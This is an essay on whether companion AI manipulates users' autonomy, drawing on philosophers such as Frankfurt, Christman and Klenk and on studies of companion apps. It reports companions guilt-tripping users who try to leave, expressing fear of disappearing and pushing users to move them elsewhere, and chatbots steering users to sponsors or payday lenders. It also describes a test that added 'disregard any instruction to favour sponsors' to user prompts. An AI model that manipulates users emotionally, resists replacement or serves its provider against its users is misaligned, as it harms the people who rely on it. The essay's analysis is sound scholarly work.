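Most philosophers share the intuition that a brainwashed person is unfree. Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* describes two competing explanations. One is that she lacks ultimate control over what she does. But no one has ultimate control over her own upbringing, so this explanation doesn't distinguish brainwashing from a strict upbringing. The other is that brainwashing damages her ability to judge and govern her desires, which an ordinary upbringing leaves intact or even strengthens. The main theories of autonomy differ over what that ability requires.

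A person can also wrong someone without doing such damage. Christman's *Constructing the Inner Citadel* (1988) distinguishes autonomy as a psychological condition from autonomy as a right against people who try to disrupt that condition. Someone who slips a hypnotic message into a friend's music violates the friend's right even if the message has no effect. A provider could likewise wrong its users with a trick that hardly changes them.

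### Endorsing one's own desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people differ from other animals because they have desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. Frankfurt calls her desire for the cigarette a first-order desire. If she wants a particular first-order desire to be the one she acts on, he calls that a second-order volition. He considers her will free when she can have the will she wants.

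Frankfurt illustrates this with three drug addicts. The unwilling addict hates his craving and tries to resist it but fails, so he takes the drug against his will. The wanton addict takes it without caring which of his desires he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. His will isn't free, because he would act on the craving even if he didn't want to. Frankfurt still holds that he takes the drug freely, because he has made the craving his own.

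Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, similarly holds that people are autonomous only when they identify with the influences that motivate them and the process by which they came to do so meets certain constraints. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, accounts like these protect choices that express a person's own values, even if other people would have chosen differently. On this view, a woman who thinks it over and still wants two hours with her AI companion every evening is autonomous, even if her friends find it odd.

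But a hypnotist could implant the second-order desire along with the first. His victim would then endorse her craving, and Frankfurt's account doesn't distinguish her from someone who endorses it for her own reasons. Companion AI makes this objection more realistic, because people use companions to think about their lives. The man who drifted away from his sister might ask his companion whether he should feel bad about it. If it tells him that he deserves company that never judges him, the companion that produced his preference has also helped produce his approval of it.

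Requiring a person to approve of their own approval only moves the problem up a level. Frankfurt replied that a person needs no further approval once they commit to a desire without reservation. He later appealed to "satisfaction", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes as an absence of restlessness or resistance. A companion AI that soothes away a user's doubts could produce this satisfaction without giving the user a better reason for what they want.

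The invented user whose daily chats grow from 15 minutes to 44 is like a willing addict, and by day 30 she thinks every minute was worth it. She passes the test of endorsement only because the companion changed her opinion of her habits as well as the habits themselves. The test can't be enough by itself, since more thorough shaping makes it easier to pass.

Frankfurt thought that when a person acts on a desire they endorse, someone else can also be to blame. In a footnote, he considers a willing addict whom another person deliberately addicted, and suggests that both may be fully responsible for the drug-taking. He compares them to two people who flick separate switches for the same light at the same moment. Each is fully responsible for the light going on, though neither is solely responsible.

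### How the desire came about

Christman's solution is to look at how a desire developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his conditions for a person to be autonomous in having a desire. In plainer words:

- She did not resist the desire as it developed, although she was paying attention, or she would not have resisted if she had been.
- Her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
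- Her reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Because the test is partly hypothetical, it also covers influences that nobody noticed at the time. A user's attachment might have been shaped by the unfinished stories, the training that favoured replies people lingered over, and her own slowly changing bedtime. If she would have stopped this process had she seen all of it happening, the desire isn't autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* explains that in later work Christman asks whether a person who reflected on a desire's history would feel alienated from it, meaning that she would judge it negatively or react to it with a negative emotion.

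Some influences work so well that people wouldn't resist them even with full knowledge of them. The philosopher Paul Benson describes a successful student who feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look" and spends a lot of time and money trying to get it. She has absorbed the fashion industry's standards so deeply that she probably wouldn't have resisted their influence even if she had been aware of it at the time.

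Christman objects to a similar account by Robert Young, in which a desire is autonomous if the person still identifies with it after learning where it came from. He argues that strong enough conditioning could control that identification too. His own account guards against this by requiring that nothing inhibit the person's self-reflection, but it is hard to say what counts as inhibiting it. Hypnosis surely does. Being lonely, tired or in love also makes people reflect less, yet we don't usually conclude that people in love have lost their autonomy.

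Mele notes that Christman's conditions, as written, require rational reflection only on how the desire developed, though Christman told him that he also wanted to require rationality in the present. The difference matters if someone sensibly starts talking to a companion AI after a bereavement, then keeps the habit long after she has stopped thinking clearly about it.

People can also reject how a desire was formed while keeping the desire. A man might resent the constant notifications that got him talking to a companion every day, yet be glad of the confidence he gained. Some people even want others to influence their choices. Christman argues that for any process that supposedly destroys autonomy, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. A user who tells her companion to nag her about exercise, with guilt if necessary, has chosen the method as well as the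 goal. Whether a guilt-inducing message violates a user's autonomy could therefore depend on whether she chose to be influenced that way.

### Other people and real options

Endorsement and history both concern what goes on in a person's mind. Theories of relational autonomy add her relationships and circumstances. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, who edited a collection on the subject in 2000, use the term for feminist theories that reject the idea that an autonomous person is a self-sufficient loner.

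Some of these theories treat relationships as causes of autonomy. Parents, teachers and friends can give people the confidence to know their own minds, or take it away. A companion might build a shy user's confidence by letting them practise disagreeing, or weaken it by agreeing so often that they find disagreement from anyone else hard to bear.

Other theories define autonomy partly by whether a person's circumstances are good enough. Marina Oshana, for example, requires that people have real power over the choices that direct their lives. Another version requires a wide enough range of significant options. By that standard, a housebound man with nobody else to talk to does not autonomously prefer his AI companion, however sincerely he endorses that preference.

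The feminist philosopher Serene Khader argues in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020) that theories of this kind lead to perverse conclusions when we use autonomy to decide when it is acceptable to override people's choices for their own good. The housebound man, for example, might have no autonomy on such a theory because he has few options. If respect for autonomy is what protects choices from interference, his disadvantage would then make it easier for outsiders to justify taking away his companion than his sociable neighbour's.

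Poor options can also change what people want. Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* describes a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides it never wanted them. This is an adaptive preference, one that adjusts to what seems available. Elster distinguishes it from learning because it happens unconsciously, to relieve the discomfort of wanting what one can't have. A lonely man might decide, after several rejections, that he never cared much for human company.

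But people with few options may also settle for what they have after careful thought. A man who takes up chess when he can no longer hike has adapted sensibly to a limit. Marilyn Friedman, another relational theorist, argues that even a woman who stays with an abusive husband may do so autonomously if staying reflects what she cares about most deeply. Friedman considers her less autonomous than someone who rejects subservience altogether, but autonomous enough that the decision is hers. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a preference comes from careful thought or from Elster's unconscious process.

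Khader separates the question of whether a preference is autonomous from the question of whether it is good for the person, which Elster treats as one. In her account, an adaptive preference is a problem because it is bad for the person's flourishing, but it may still be autonomous. So we can worry about the lonely man's preference for an AI companion without claiming that it isn't really his. We can still offer him better options, but we have little justification for overruling him.

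Companion apps don't usually cause their users' loneliness. But a user who spends her free evenings with an AI companion may get fewer invitations, and the app would then have helped narrow the options she adapts to.

### What makes influence manipulative?

A user could pass all of these tests and still have a complaint about how a provider treated her. Theories of manipulation cover that complaint because they are about the influence itself.

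In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define online manipulation as the covert use of information technology to influence decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how people make them. Their law review article *Online Manipulation* (2018) describes manipulation as "hidden influence" and gives advertisements aimed at vulnerable teenagers as one example. Secrecy matters because a person can't weigh or resist an influence that she doesn't know about.

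But Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that manipulation is sometimes overt. Guilt trips often work on people who know exactly what is happening. De Freitas and colleagues' definition of emotional manipulation at a goodbye doesn't require secrecy either. It covers any message that invokes a specific emotion, after the user has signalled that she is leaving, in an attempt to override her intention by exploiting emotional vulnerability. Defenders of the hidden-influence view could reply that something usually is hidden. A user can see the companion's plea, but she can't see whether anyone will really be lonely if she leaves, or how much the company gains if she stays.

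The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in the 1990s that manipulating someone means trying to make her fall short of ideals for belief, desire and emotion. Roughly, her beliefs should follow the evidence, her desires should fit what she thinks she has reason to do, and her emotions should suit the situation. A companion's false claim of loneliness could make a user fall short of all three, by believing something untrue, wanting to stay against her better judgement, and feeling guilt that the situation doesn't call for. Noggle uses the influencer's own ideals as the standard, so a man who sincerely passes on a false rumour isn't manipulating anyone.

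Noggle's account does not easily explain manipulation that works through pressure alone. The woman who bought more messages to end a quarrel with her AI boyfriend may have reasoned well, since she wanted peace and paying was the quickest way to get it. If the app still manipulated her, it did so by worsening her situation rather than her reasoning.

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulation is negligent influence. He focuses on what manipulators fail to do rather than what they try to do. They don't choose their method for its potential to reveal reasons to the other person. He used to call this carelessness, but explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the word misleadingly suggested lazy people instead of clever schemers, so he now calls it indifference. A company fits this description closely if it selects its chatbot's replies by how long they keep people talking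 and doesn't care whether they show anyone a good reason to stay.

However, many harmless things do the same. A host who dims the lights and puts on music wants her guests to stay, but the lighting doesn't show them any reason to. A chatbot's jokes and friendly tone are similar. Unless the indifference test can exclude pleasant surroundings, it seems to count most sociable behaviour as manipulative.

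Researchers also disagree about whether manipulation always reduces autonomy. Susser and colleagues regard the challenge to autonomy as a deeper harm than any money the victim loses. In their reply, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock argue that a victim of manipulation can remain fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether any autonomy was lost. Christman's distinction between autonomy as a condition and autonomy as a right allows both views to be partly right. Manipulation may always violate the right, but how much it damages the condition varies from case to case.

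### Whose intention would it be?

On Noggle's account, manipulation requires someone who tries to lead the user astray. Science fiction makes the manipulator easy to identify. In the film *Ex Machina*, which Klenk uses to introduce *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, a humanlike machine schemes against an engineer. The manipulator is harder to identify when a real companion AI begs its user not to leave, because the candidates include the provider that wrote its instructions, the raters who preferred clingy replies, the stranger who created the character, and the model itself.

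Often, neither the people who shaped a companion's reply nor the model itself clearly intended to mislead the user. A rater may have found the reply sweet, and someone who invents a jealous lover is writing fiction. Philosophers disagree about whether a model that predicts text can intend anything. If manipulation strictly requires intention, a companion that pressures thousands of people every night might not count as manipulating any of them.

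Klenk's account avoids this result because it doesn't require anyone to intend the harm. His *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* focuses instead on non-accidental influence, which can include that of recommender systems and generative AI. If a reply survived training because it lengthened chats, its influence isn't accidental, even if nobody wrote it. The spread of "delve" to podcasts looks much more accidental, since there is no sign that anyone selected the word for its effect on how listeners talk.

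Other philosophers think what matters is whether a person is subject to another agent's will. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, raise difficulties for several views of this type. Such views have some merit, since most people would mind more if a company had planned their attachment than if it had come from loneliness during a long winter. But if automated training produced the attachment and nobody planned it, these views seem to put it in the same class as an attachment that came from loneliness.

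That is too lenient when the provider releases the product after its own tests have revealed the effect. The provider's knowledge of the effect is also easier to establish than a plan, because tests leave records.

### How the tests apply to five cases

The table gives a verdict on a typical version of each case. Researchers who studied these cases mostly didn't ask people what they thought of their own desires or how they would have reacted if they had known all the facts, so the verdicts depend on guesses about how people would have answered.

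| Case | Would she endorse it? | Would she accept its history? | Does she have real options? | Is it manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying after a guilt-laden goodbye | Often not | Probably not | Yes, if leaving is easy | Probably |
| Wanting a companion more while enjoying it less | Depends on how she sees the want | Probably not | Depends what else she has | Only if no intention is needed |
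| Preferring AI to people after good experience | Yes | Yes | Depends who else is available | No |
| Keeping a sponsored book after disclosure | Apparently | Unclear | Yes | Probably, when she chose it |
| Borrowing a word without noticing | She has no view | Usually | Yes | No |

The tests give the most similar results when a companion answers a goodbye with guilt. A user who has said goodnight wants to leave and presumably wants to act on that desire. In the Jessie experiment, most people who answered such replies repeated that they were leaving. If the user stays and wishes she hadn't, she resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, though the pull on her is far weaker and she could have resisted it. She would probably also reject how she came to that decision if she learned that nobody was going to be lonely.

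Still, the effect on her autonomy is small. She loses a few minutes of sleep but keeps her ability to judge. The plea violates her right to autonomy more clearly than it damages her capacity for it. The effect becomes more serious if months of pleas teach her to feel responsible for the companion, because she may then endorse the guilt that keeps her there.

When someone wants a companion AI more while enjoying it less, there may be no single message to object to. Frankfurt's test depends on what she thinks of this desire. She is like his unwilling addict if it dismays her, and closer to his wanton if she has never considered it. Gary Watson, who criticised Frankfurt's theory, would ask whether she values the time she spends with the companion or only wants it. If she neither enjoys nor values that time, her strong desire for it poorly reflects her own judgement.

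Christman's test seems to give a clearer answer, since most people who watched their enjoyment fall and their craving grow would have a reason to resist the change. But a user's autonomy could suffer without the provider having wronged her. In the four-week British trial, falling enjoyment with growing craving was nearly as common with cold chatbots as with warm ones, so a provider would be to blame mainly for the extra cases its design produced, and more so if it knew about them.

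### Learning from good experience

The case most favourable to a provider is one in which a user comes to prefer AI because it has served her well. Suppose she expects a chatbot to be a poor listener, tries one after a bad day at work, and finds it patient and helpful. Next time she chooses it over a stranger. She would endorse that preference and would not object to how it formed, because she learned something true from her own experience and nobody hid anything from her. The provider does well even by Klenk's standard, because a good conversation shows her a reason to come back. Elster, too, distinguishes learning from the process that turned the fox against the grapes.

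Learning that something is good doesn't make a person less autonomous just because the provider profits. A customer who finds that a baker's bread is good and returns for more is no less autonomous because the baker gains. The five-minute experiments with an AI or a stranger mostly involve this kind of learning.

This defence holds only as far as the lesson is true, so it doesn't cover someone who prefers a companion because its warm manner has convinced her that it loves her.

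The user may also have learned what AI company is like without learning the same about human company. If she always chooses AI, her preference could be reasonable given what she knows, and she could fully endorse it, even if it rests on an untested fear of other people. If she has stopped wanting human company because it seems out of reach, her preference begins to look like what Elster calls sour grapes.

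Cases are harder to judge when a good experience changes a person's standards. A man who finds his sister tiring after months of a companion's patient replies has learned that the companion is more patient than she is. He may also have become less tolerant of ordinary impatience. He might welcome the lesson but regret the change in himself, and so accept one part of how his preference formed and reject the other. Asking him whether he endorses the preference as a whole would hide that difference.

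### A book kept and a word borrowed

In the book experiment, most people who had kept a sponsored book still wanted it after learning that the chatbot had steered them. Their choices would be autonomous under Young's test because they survived that knowledge, and people apparently endorsed them, though little was at stake. Christman's reply applies in a mild form, since the sales pitch may have created the conviction that survived, perhaps through an exaggerated description that nobody had corrected.

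How we classify the steering doesn't depend on whether people kept their books. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so the method wasn't designed to help people find a book they had good reason to read. On Klenk's account, the steering is therefore wrong whether or not the chatbot labelled its promotions. The label matters more on Susser and colleagues' account, because it makes the steering less hidden. On any of these accounts, a reader who stands by her book afterwards has made the choice her own, but that doesn't make the steering acceptable, just as the willing addict's delight doesn't excuse the person who addicted him.

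Borrowing a word from a chatbot involves almost nothing wrong, even though the influence is nearly all hidden. In the picture game, hardly anyone noticed a pattern in the chatbot's use of words such as "mug" or "cup". Few people have second-order desires about which nouns they use, so there is nothing for Frankfurt's test to assess. Most wouldn't mind learning where the word came from, which satisfies Christman's test. The researchers chose the words deliberately, but getting someone to say "mug" didn't exploit a weakness or benefit anyone at the speaker's expense. Secrecy therefore can't be sufficient for manipulation, even if some accounts make it necessary.

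"Delve" is a less clear case, because some speakers apparently did stop using it once they recognised it as a sign of AI. The answer to Christman's question can therefore change as a word takes on new associations.

The objection to a borrowed word is stronger if the word carries a judgement. Suppose a companion regularly described its user's friends as "draining", and she began to use the word too, first in the chats and then in her own thoughts. It would affect how she saw her friends, even if she never noticed where it came from. If she later traced it to the companion, she would have a much better reason to reject it than the people who started saying "mug".

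## Is a companion's influence different from a friend's?

Friends can persuade us to like a band or leave a marriage. Partners change what we eat, when we go to bed and sometimes how we vote. Advertisers are paid to try to change what we want. A defender of companion AI can fairly ask why a chatbot should have to meet a standard that we don't apply to any of them.

### The case for leaving companions alone

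Many adults choose their companions and think the relationship has done them good. Lee and colleagues interviewed 13 people in relationships with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Five valued having somewhere to talk without being judged, three said the relationship had helped them work through trauma, and three said it had helped them develop as people. One called their relationship "the most healing one that I had until now". Another said theirs helped them "to be more social with humans".

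The researchers found these users through companion communities and TikTok accounts about AI companionship, where people who regretted trying a companion are less likely to post, so the sample leans towards favourable views. Still, an outsider would need a good reason to tell these users they are wrong about their own lives.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made a version of this defence in 2025. He has little sympathy for paternalistic objections to personalised AI, because they would apply equally to what people choose for themselves. He also thinks companies could build companions that encourage users to make friends and go outside, and that enough people would want these companions for them to survive alongside exploitative ones.

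But Mowshowitz accepts one objection, that a system might serve its developer at the user's expense. Competition would limit this if users could easily leave, but he is less sure that they can once a chatbot has learned a lot about them.

### Whose side is it on?

A friend can have divided loyalties too. She may sell insurance, or want you to stay in town because she would miss you. But you usually know roughly what her interests are and can allow for them. A companion's provider has an interest in your time and money, while the character talks as if only you mattered.

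In *The Fake Friend Dilemma*, Erickson (2026) names the problem that arises when people trust an AI system that appears supportive but pursues goals that conflict with their own. Erickson lists four kinds of harm that can follow: covert advertising, political propaganda, behavioural nudges and surveillance.

A chatbot's good manners are poor evidence of whose goals it serves. *AI and My Values* (2026), a study of how people view chatbots' understanding of their values, found that 65% of participants accepted that AI can understand human values, while 35% believed it can have them. The study also points out that a system can mirror a person's values perfectly and still act against their interests.

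One reply is that human friends can be fake too. Con artists befriend lonely people, and some people recruit friends into dubious sales schemes. Another reply is that trust may give a provider less power than assumed in the argument, since trust made no clear difference in the eight-week experiment on basic income.

Companions also sometimes act against their provider's interests. Many of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed had moved a companion from ChatGPT to a competitor's chatbot, or thought about it, and many said the companion had encouraged the move. Some companions expressed panic or a fear of disappearing. OpenAI had nothing to gain from losing these customers, so a more likely explanation is that the model was continuing the story of a threatened lover. That is still emotional pressure, but the fake friend dilemma describes the provider's incentives better than it describes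 every reply a companion gives.

Salespeople and social media companies have divided loyalties too, but customers expect a salesperson to sell, and a social media feed doesn't say it misses its users. The nearest human equivalent to a companion AI is a friend who secretly earns a commission, and most people would mind that much more than an advertisement.

### A friend who needs nothing

Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, an article on companion apps, object that a companion has no needs or vulnerabilities of its own. The user therefore can't look after it and misses the sense of purpose that people get from mattering to someone else. A friend's needs also limit her influence, though Muldoon and Parke don't make this point. She gets tired, has problems of her own, and eventually tells the user to go home.

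Some users know this and don't mind. One user told Lee and colleagues that the companion "doesn't love me back" and added, "I don't have a problem with this." A companion's lack of needs can even be an advantage. A friend might discourage you from taking a job abroad for fear of being lonely, but a chatbot won't be lonely if you go.

Therapy is also one-sided, since clients aren't supposed to look after their therapists, but therapists are subject to malpractice law. Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* reports law professor Clare Huntington's view that companion users get the emotional feel of such a service "without any of its safeguards". She suggests that lawmakers borrow principles of vulnerability, duty and care from family law.

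Relationships without mutual need are common, but it is unusual for a product to simulate needs of its own. A therapist who ended each session by begging her client not to leave would be abusing her position, and some companion apps routinely produce similar pleas when users try to end a conversation.

### Can a company sell intimacy?

Muldoon and Parke's larger argument is that a company can profit by prolonging the loneliness it claims to relieve, which they call the engagement–wellbeing paradox. Their term "cruel companionship" adapts "cruel optimism", the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's name for attachment to something that promises happiness but stands in the way of it. A lonely person turns to an app for connection, but the company earns more if he stays attached to the app than if he finds what he was looking for.

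They describe three ways this could happen. Constant affirmation makes the user want more of the app. The company controls the relationship, while only the user can get hurt. Easy company replaces harder relationships with people, so the user gets out of practice with them. They add that many apps present their characters as docile, endlessly attentive women, which could change what users come to expect from human partners. That would be serious preference shaping, but they present it as a risk and don't measure it.

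The first difficulty with the argument is that people already pay for care. Therapists and home carers sell attention, and a therapist paid by the hour also earns more from a client who doesn't get better. We don't usually conclude that the care is worthless. We rely on professional standards and trust that most therapists would be ashamed to keep a client for the money.

The evidence on loneliness doesn't clearly support either side. The four-week British trial found no difference in loneliness between people who used warm chatbots and people who used cold ones. This is some evidence against a company's claim to cure loneliness, and against the prediction that attachment deepens isolation, though a month with a research chatbot may be too short to test that prediction. Muldoon and Parke accept that companions may offer cheap, accessible support, and that their own account doesn't fit every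 user.

They also blame a decline in public investment in mental health care and community life, which leaves people to buy what they once shared. If they are right, taking away a lonely man's AI companion would not bring back the youth club or the clinic. Their argument is a stronger case for building better alternatives than for restricting the apps.

### One-way knowledge

Friends learn about each other at roughly the same rate. Someone using a companion AI may reveal her debts, diagnosis and doubts about her marriage while learning almost nothing about the company that stores this information. According to Muldoon and Parke, a Mozilla Foundation review of 11 romantic chatbots found that more than 90% sold user data to third parties.

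A therapist also knows far more about her client than he knows about her, but she has to keep it confidential. Social media companies collect a lot of information too, mostly from what people click on and post. But people tell a companion things they would never post, so its provider can collect more intimate information than a social media company can.

A companion's knowledge of the user can also help her. Mowshowitz asks whether someone seeking budgeting or career advice would get better answers from a system that knows about her health and her boss. She probably would, as long as the system uses that knowledge in her interest. One-way knowledge is dangerous mainly because a system that also serves its provider can use it to influence her more effectively.

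### Millions of users at once

A bad friend can harm only a few people, and our other friends usually influence us in different directions. A provider can change how a companion talks to millions of people in an afternoon. Broadcasters and social media companies have reached that many people for years, but a broadcaster says the same thing to everyone. A companion adapts to each person, as a therapist does, but it can do this with millions of people.

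Small effects matter more when they reach many people. In the British trial, one extra person in 23 came to want a warm chatbot more while liking it less. Nobody would notice an effect of that size in a single circle of friends. If the same rate held among a million users of a companion app, which no one has tested, it would mean about 43,000 extra people.

Scale also makes mistakes easier to fix, because a provider can correct a companion for all its users at once, which nobody can do with people's friends. When OpenAI decided in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o too flattering, it withdrew the update within days.

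### The power to rewrite a companion

In February 2023, Luka, the company behind Replika, removed erotic role-play from the app. Muldoon and Parke describe the removal as brief. Users found that companions they had known for months or years had become "cold" and "distant". Some were so upset that moderators of Replika forums on Reddit posted suicide prevention information.

The company took away intimacy that some Replika users loved, but other users had been getting sexual attention they didn't want. A study of app reviews that Muldoon and Parke cite found about 800 complaints that Replika's characters had brought up sex uninvited and ignored requests to stop. In both cases the company controlled what the character would do, and users could only accept that or leave.

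Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, argues that this power sets companions apart from friends. Personal relationships, in Lange's view, depend on three conditions:

- What each party contributes comes from within the relationship, not from an outsider's specifications.
- No outsider can decide at will how either party behaves in it.
- No outsider can replace either party while the relationship appears to continue.

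Companions fail all three. An employer can affect how your friend behaves at work, and a therapist may change her outlook, but she can resist both, and neither can rewrite her personality overnight, as a provider can with a companion's. If your friend turns cold, you can ask her why. If a companion turns cold because its provider changed it, the user can ask too, but the companion didn't make the decision and can't answer for it. Lange concludes that it is wrong, unless other considerations outweigh it, to design a product that invites the trust and commitment of a personal relationship while the provider keeps this power.

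A company can revise a companion you confide in while keeping its name and its memories of you, which has no close human parallel. Of the five differences, this one seems the most specific to AI. Losing a companion isn't a new kind of loss, since friends disappear, people change suddenly through illness or grief, and television writers kill off characters that viewers love.

Once a user prefers a particular companion, the provider can change that companion or its price. Replika users' distress when the provider changed their companions suggests that many had strong preferences by then, whoever had shaped them.

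### How users steer back

Users have some power of their own. The people Lee and colleagues studied wrote standing instructions that set a companion's traits, or let a personality emerge and guided it through conversation. They also kept records of shared milestones. When an update changed a companion's manner, they repeated phrases from past conversations to restore the old one, or copied the records to another company's chatbot. One participant who had moved a companion to Grok found it much the same, "maybe a little less poetic".

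The effort users put into coping with model changes partly reflects the provider's power. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 with little warning. In 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit community for people with AI partners, about a third of the discussion concerned model changes and how to cope with them. Some people described their companions as "lobotomized" or "censored". Others preferred the new version, and one was glad that the companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". The 43 people who answered a survey rated the company's influence on their relationship about as highly as the companion's.

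One interviewee credited a companion with a much larger change, leaving a religion. Friends and lovers have long led people into and out of religions. No provider obviously profits from this change. It may have been as autonomous as any other change of faith, if the companion helped the person think rather than wearing them down.

The same person had shaped the companion's personality with written instructions, which nobody can do with a friend. A believer with private doubts could, without quite meaning to, design a companion that draws them out. The influence might then be more the believer's own, since they chose its source, but they might also be hearing their own doubts repeated by a companion that seemed independent. Lee and colleagues report that several users valued moments when a companion disagreed with them, and took the disagreement as a sign that the companion was authentic.

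This participant's husband had once asked them to end the AI relationship. The participant explained that they loved the companion, but "Not like I love you". A friend can cause the same trouble in a marriage.

### Would a duty of loyalty help?

In TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties*, the law professor Nita Farahany says, "Your doctor has a fiduciary duty to you. ChatGPT doesn't." A fiduciary is someone, such as a doctor or trustee, who must put another person's interests first because that person relies on their judgement and can't easily check it. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) proposes holding chatbots to this standard when their design invites people to treat them as advisers. Erickson answers the objection that nobody expects loyalty from a hammer by saying that the duty would fall on the companies.

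*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) explains why a fiduciary duty could apply without a formal promise. A companion that constantly expresses concern for the user invites her to rely on it, and the provider designed it to do so. Fiduciary law can treat such conduct as an undertaking, even if the terms of service deny it.

The duty is strict. A trustee who puts the trust's money into a business she profits from breaches it even if the investment does well, because her own interest affected her judgement. Likewise, a provider that trains a companion to increase retention breaches the duty even if no user is harmed. Meta's stated goal of increasing engagement with its AI characters would probably count as a breach, though Lange doesn't discuss it.

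Lange argues that loyalty requires training the companion on signals that track real benefit to users. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect guide to that benefit, and relying on them becomes disloyal if the provider knows they mislead but won't correct them because doing so would reduce engagement. A provider must remove a conflict of interest if it can. Otherwise it must keep the conflict from affecting its decisions, for example by separating the staff who are responsible for engagement from those who design the companion's behaviour. If neither works, it must stop the conflicted activity.

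Erickson would sometimes accept disclosure instead. For example, a chatbot could tell a user who asks about loans that payday lenders have funded its maker. Lange is more doubtful about warnings, because people forget them or assume they don't apply to the present conversation. The weak effect of labels in the book experiment supports Lange's doubt.

Legal experience gives some reason for caution. Marks notes in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that a proposal made more than a decade ago to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries never took hold in law, though he doesn't blame the fiduciary idea itself. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares twelve state laws on companion chatbots, which focus on matters such as disclosure, minors and crises. The technology policy think tank ITIF warns in *AI Companions Risk Over Regulation With State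 Legislation* (2025) that a vague duty of loyalty could make companies so cautious that companions become harder for everyone to use. The users who grieved when their chatbots turned cold experienced a similar loss.

A duty of loyalty would directly answer the objection about divided loyalty, and much of the worry about one-way knowledge. It would not give a companion needs of its own or reduce the number of people one company influences. Lange relies on related duties to limit the provider's power to rewrite companions: it must notify users of changes and act only on grounds they have authorised. These duties would forbid some well-meant changes. A provider would breach them if it made a companion more argumentative because it thought users needed that, even if it were right. On this view, whether Luka wronged its users would depend partly on why it removed the role-play.

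The hardest part is deciding what loyalty to a companion's user would require. A doctor serves her patient's health, and a trustee looks after money. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* proposes a similar duty for AI agents that carry out tasks, but limits it to the task the user has delegated, and companionship involves no such task. The hypothetical user who at first wanted to spend 20 minutes a day with her companion, and a month later was glad to spend 44, has two views of her own interests, and a loyal provider would still have to choose between them.

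## What can users, providers and lawmakers do about it?

A traveller looking for a cheap flight at a sensible hour already knows what she wants, so nobody has to decide which of her possible preferences to serve. She can also stick to that preference without help, at least when a chatbot is trying to sell her something else.

### Asking for a comparison

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated a test by Wu and colleagues in which chatbots often favoured a company's sponsors. The chatbot worked for a booking site that had a deal with three airlines. It could recommend a sponsored flight to Mumbai for $1,200 to $1,500, or an unsponsored one on a similar schedule for $500 to $700. Maier and colleagues ran the test on ten models with downloadable weights and two older OpenAI models, and tried adding one of four short requests to the user's message.

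| What the user added | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

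Asking the chatbot to be independent was the least effective approach, apparently because some models treated the request as role-play and kept following the company's instructions. The table request worked better than even a change to the site's own instructions. When the researchers used those instructions to tell GPT-4o to serve only the customer, it still recommended the sponsored flight 26% of the time.

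The paper's title attributes the benefit to the table, but the most effective request also told the model to choose on price. On the open models, a request that stated the price rule without asking for a table did almost as well. Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from stating a criterion, which helps only if the user has one and the products can be ranked by it. Price, for example, is little help in choosing a novel to read. A table can also show only the options that the chatbot has. Here it had both flights, but a provider could defeat the request by leaving out the cheaper one.

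Maier and colleagues tested models, not people, and none of the models was a companion app. They also found a problem that they think users can't fix by being better informed. When a user described money troubles, the two OpenAI models promoted payday lenders in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Someone telling a companion about her debts is more like that user than like the traveller, and is unlikely to ask for a table.

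### Choosing a cooler style

Someone who is worried about how much she wants the companion itself could ask it to be less personal, since a comparison doesn't help with that worry. Kirk and colleagues found, using simulated users, that ordinary chatbots respond to such requests. OpenAI added settings for ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm in December 2025.

The four-week British trial gives some reason to expect this to work, since people with cooler versions of the chatbot ended up wanting AI companionship less than people with warm ones. The topic of conversation mattered at least as much as the chatbot's manner. In the month-long ChatGPT trial, people who kept to non-personal topics hardly changed their minds about whom to confide in. A user who has someone else to confide in could therefore use the chatbot for Spanish practice and talk to that person about her bad days.

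But in both trials the researchers assigned the style or the topic. No one has shown that people who choose a cooler style themselves stick with it, and attached users have the least desire to try.

### What providers can change

The best-tested design remedy is a clean exit, in which the companion answers a goodbye with a goodbye. In the Jessie experiment, people left sooner after a neutral farewell than after any of the manipulative replies, and Flourish shows that a clean exit is feasible. Outsiders can also easily check for one by sending a few hundred goodbyes.

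However, a clean exit only prevents the companion from delaying a user's departure, which is the least of the changes that might worry a user. A companion that lets a user leave at night can still send a teasing notification the next morning. Training can also move the pressure elsewhere without anyone planning it, as happened with Williams and colleagues' booking assistant.

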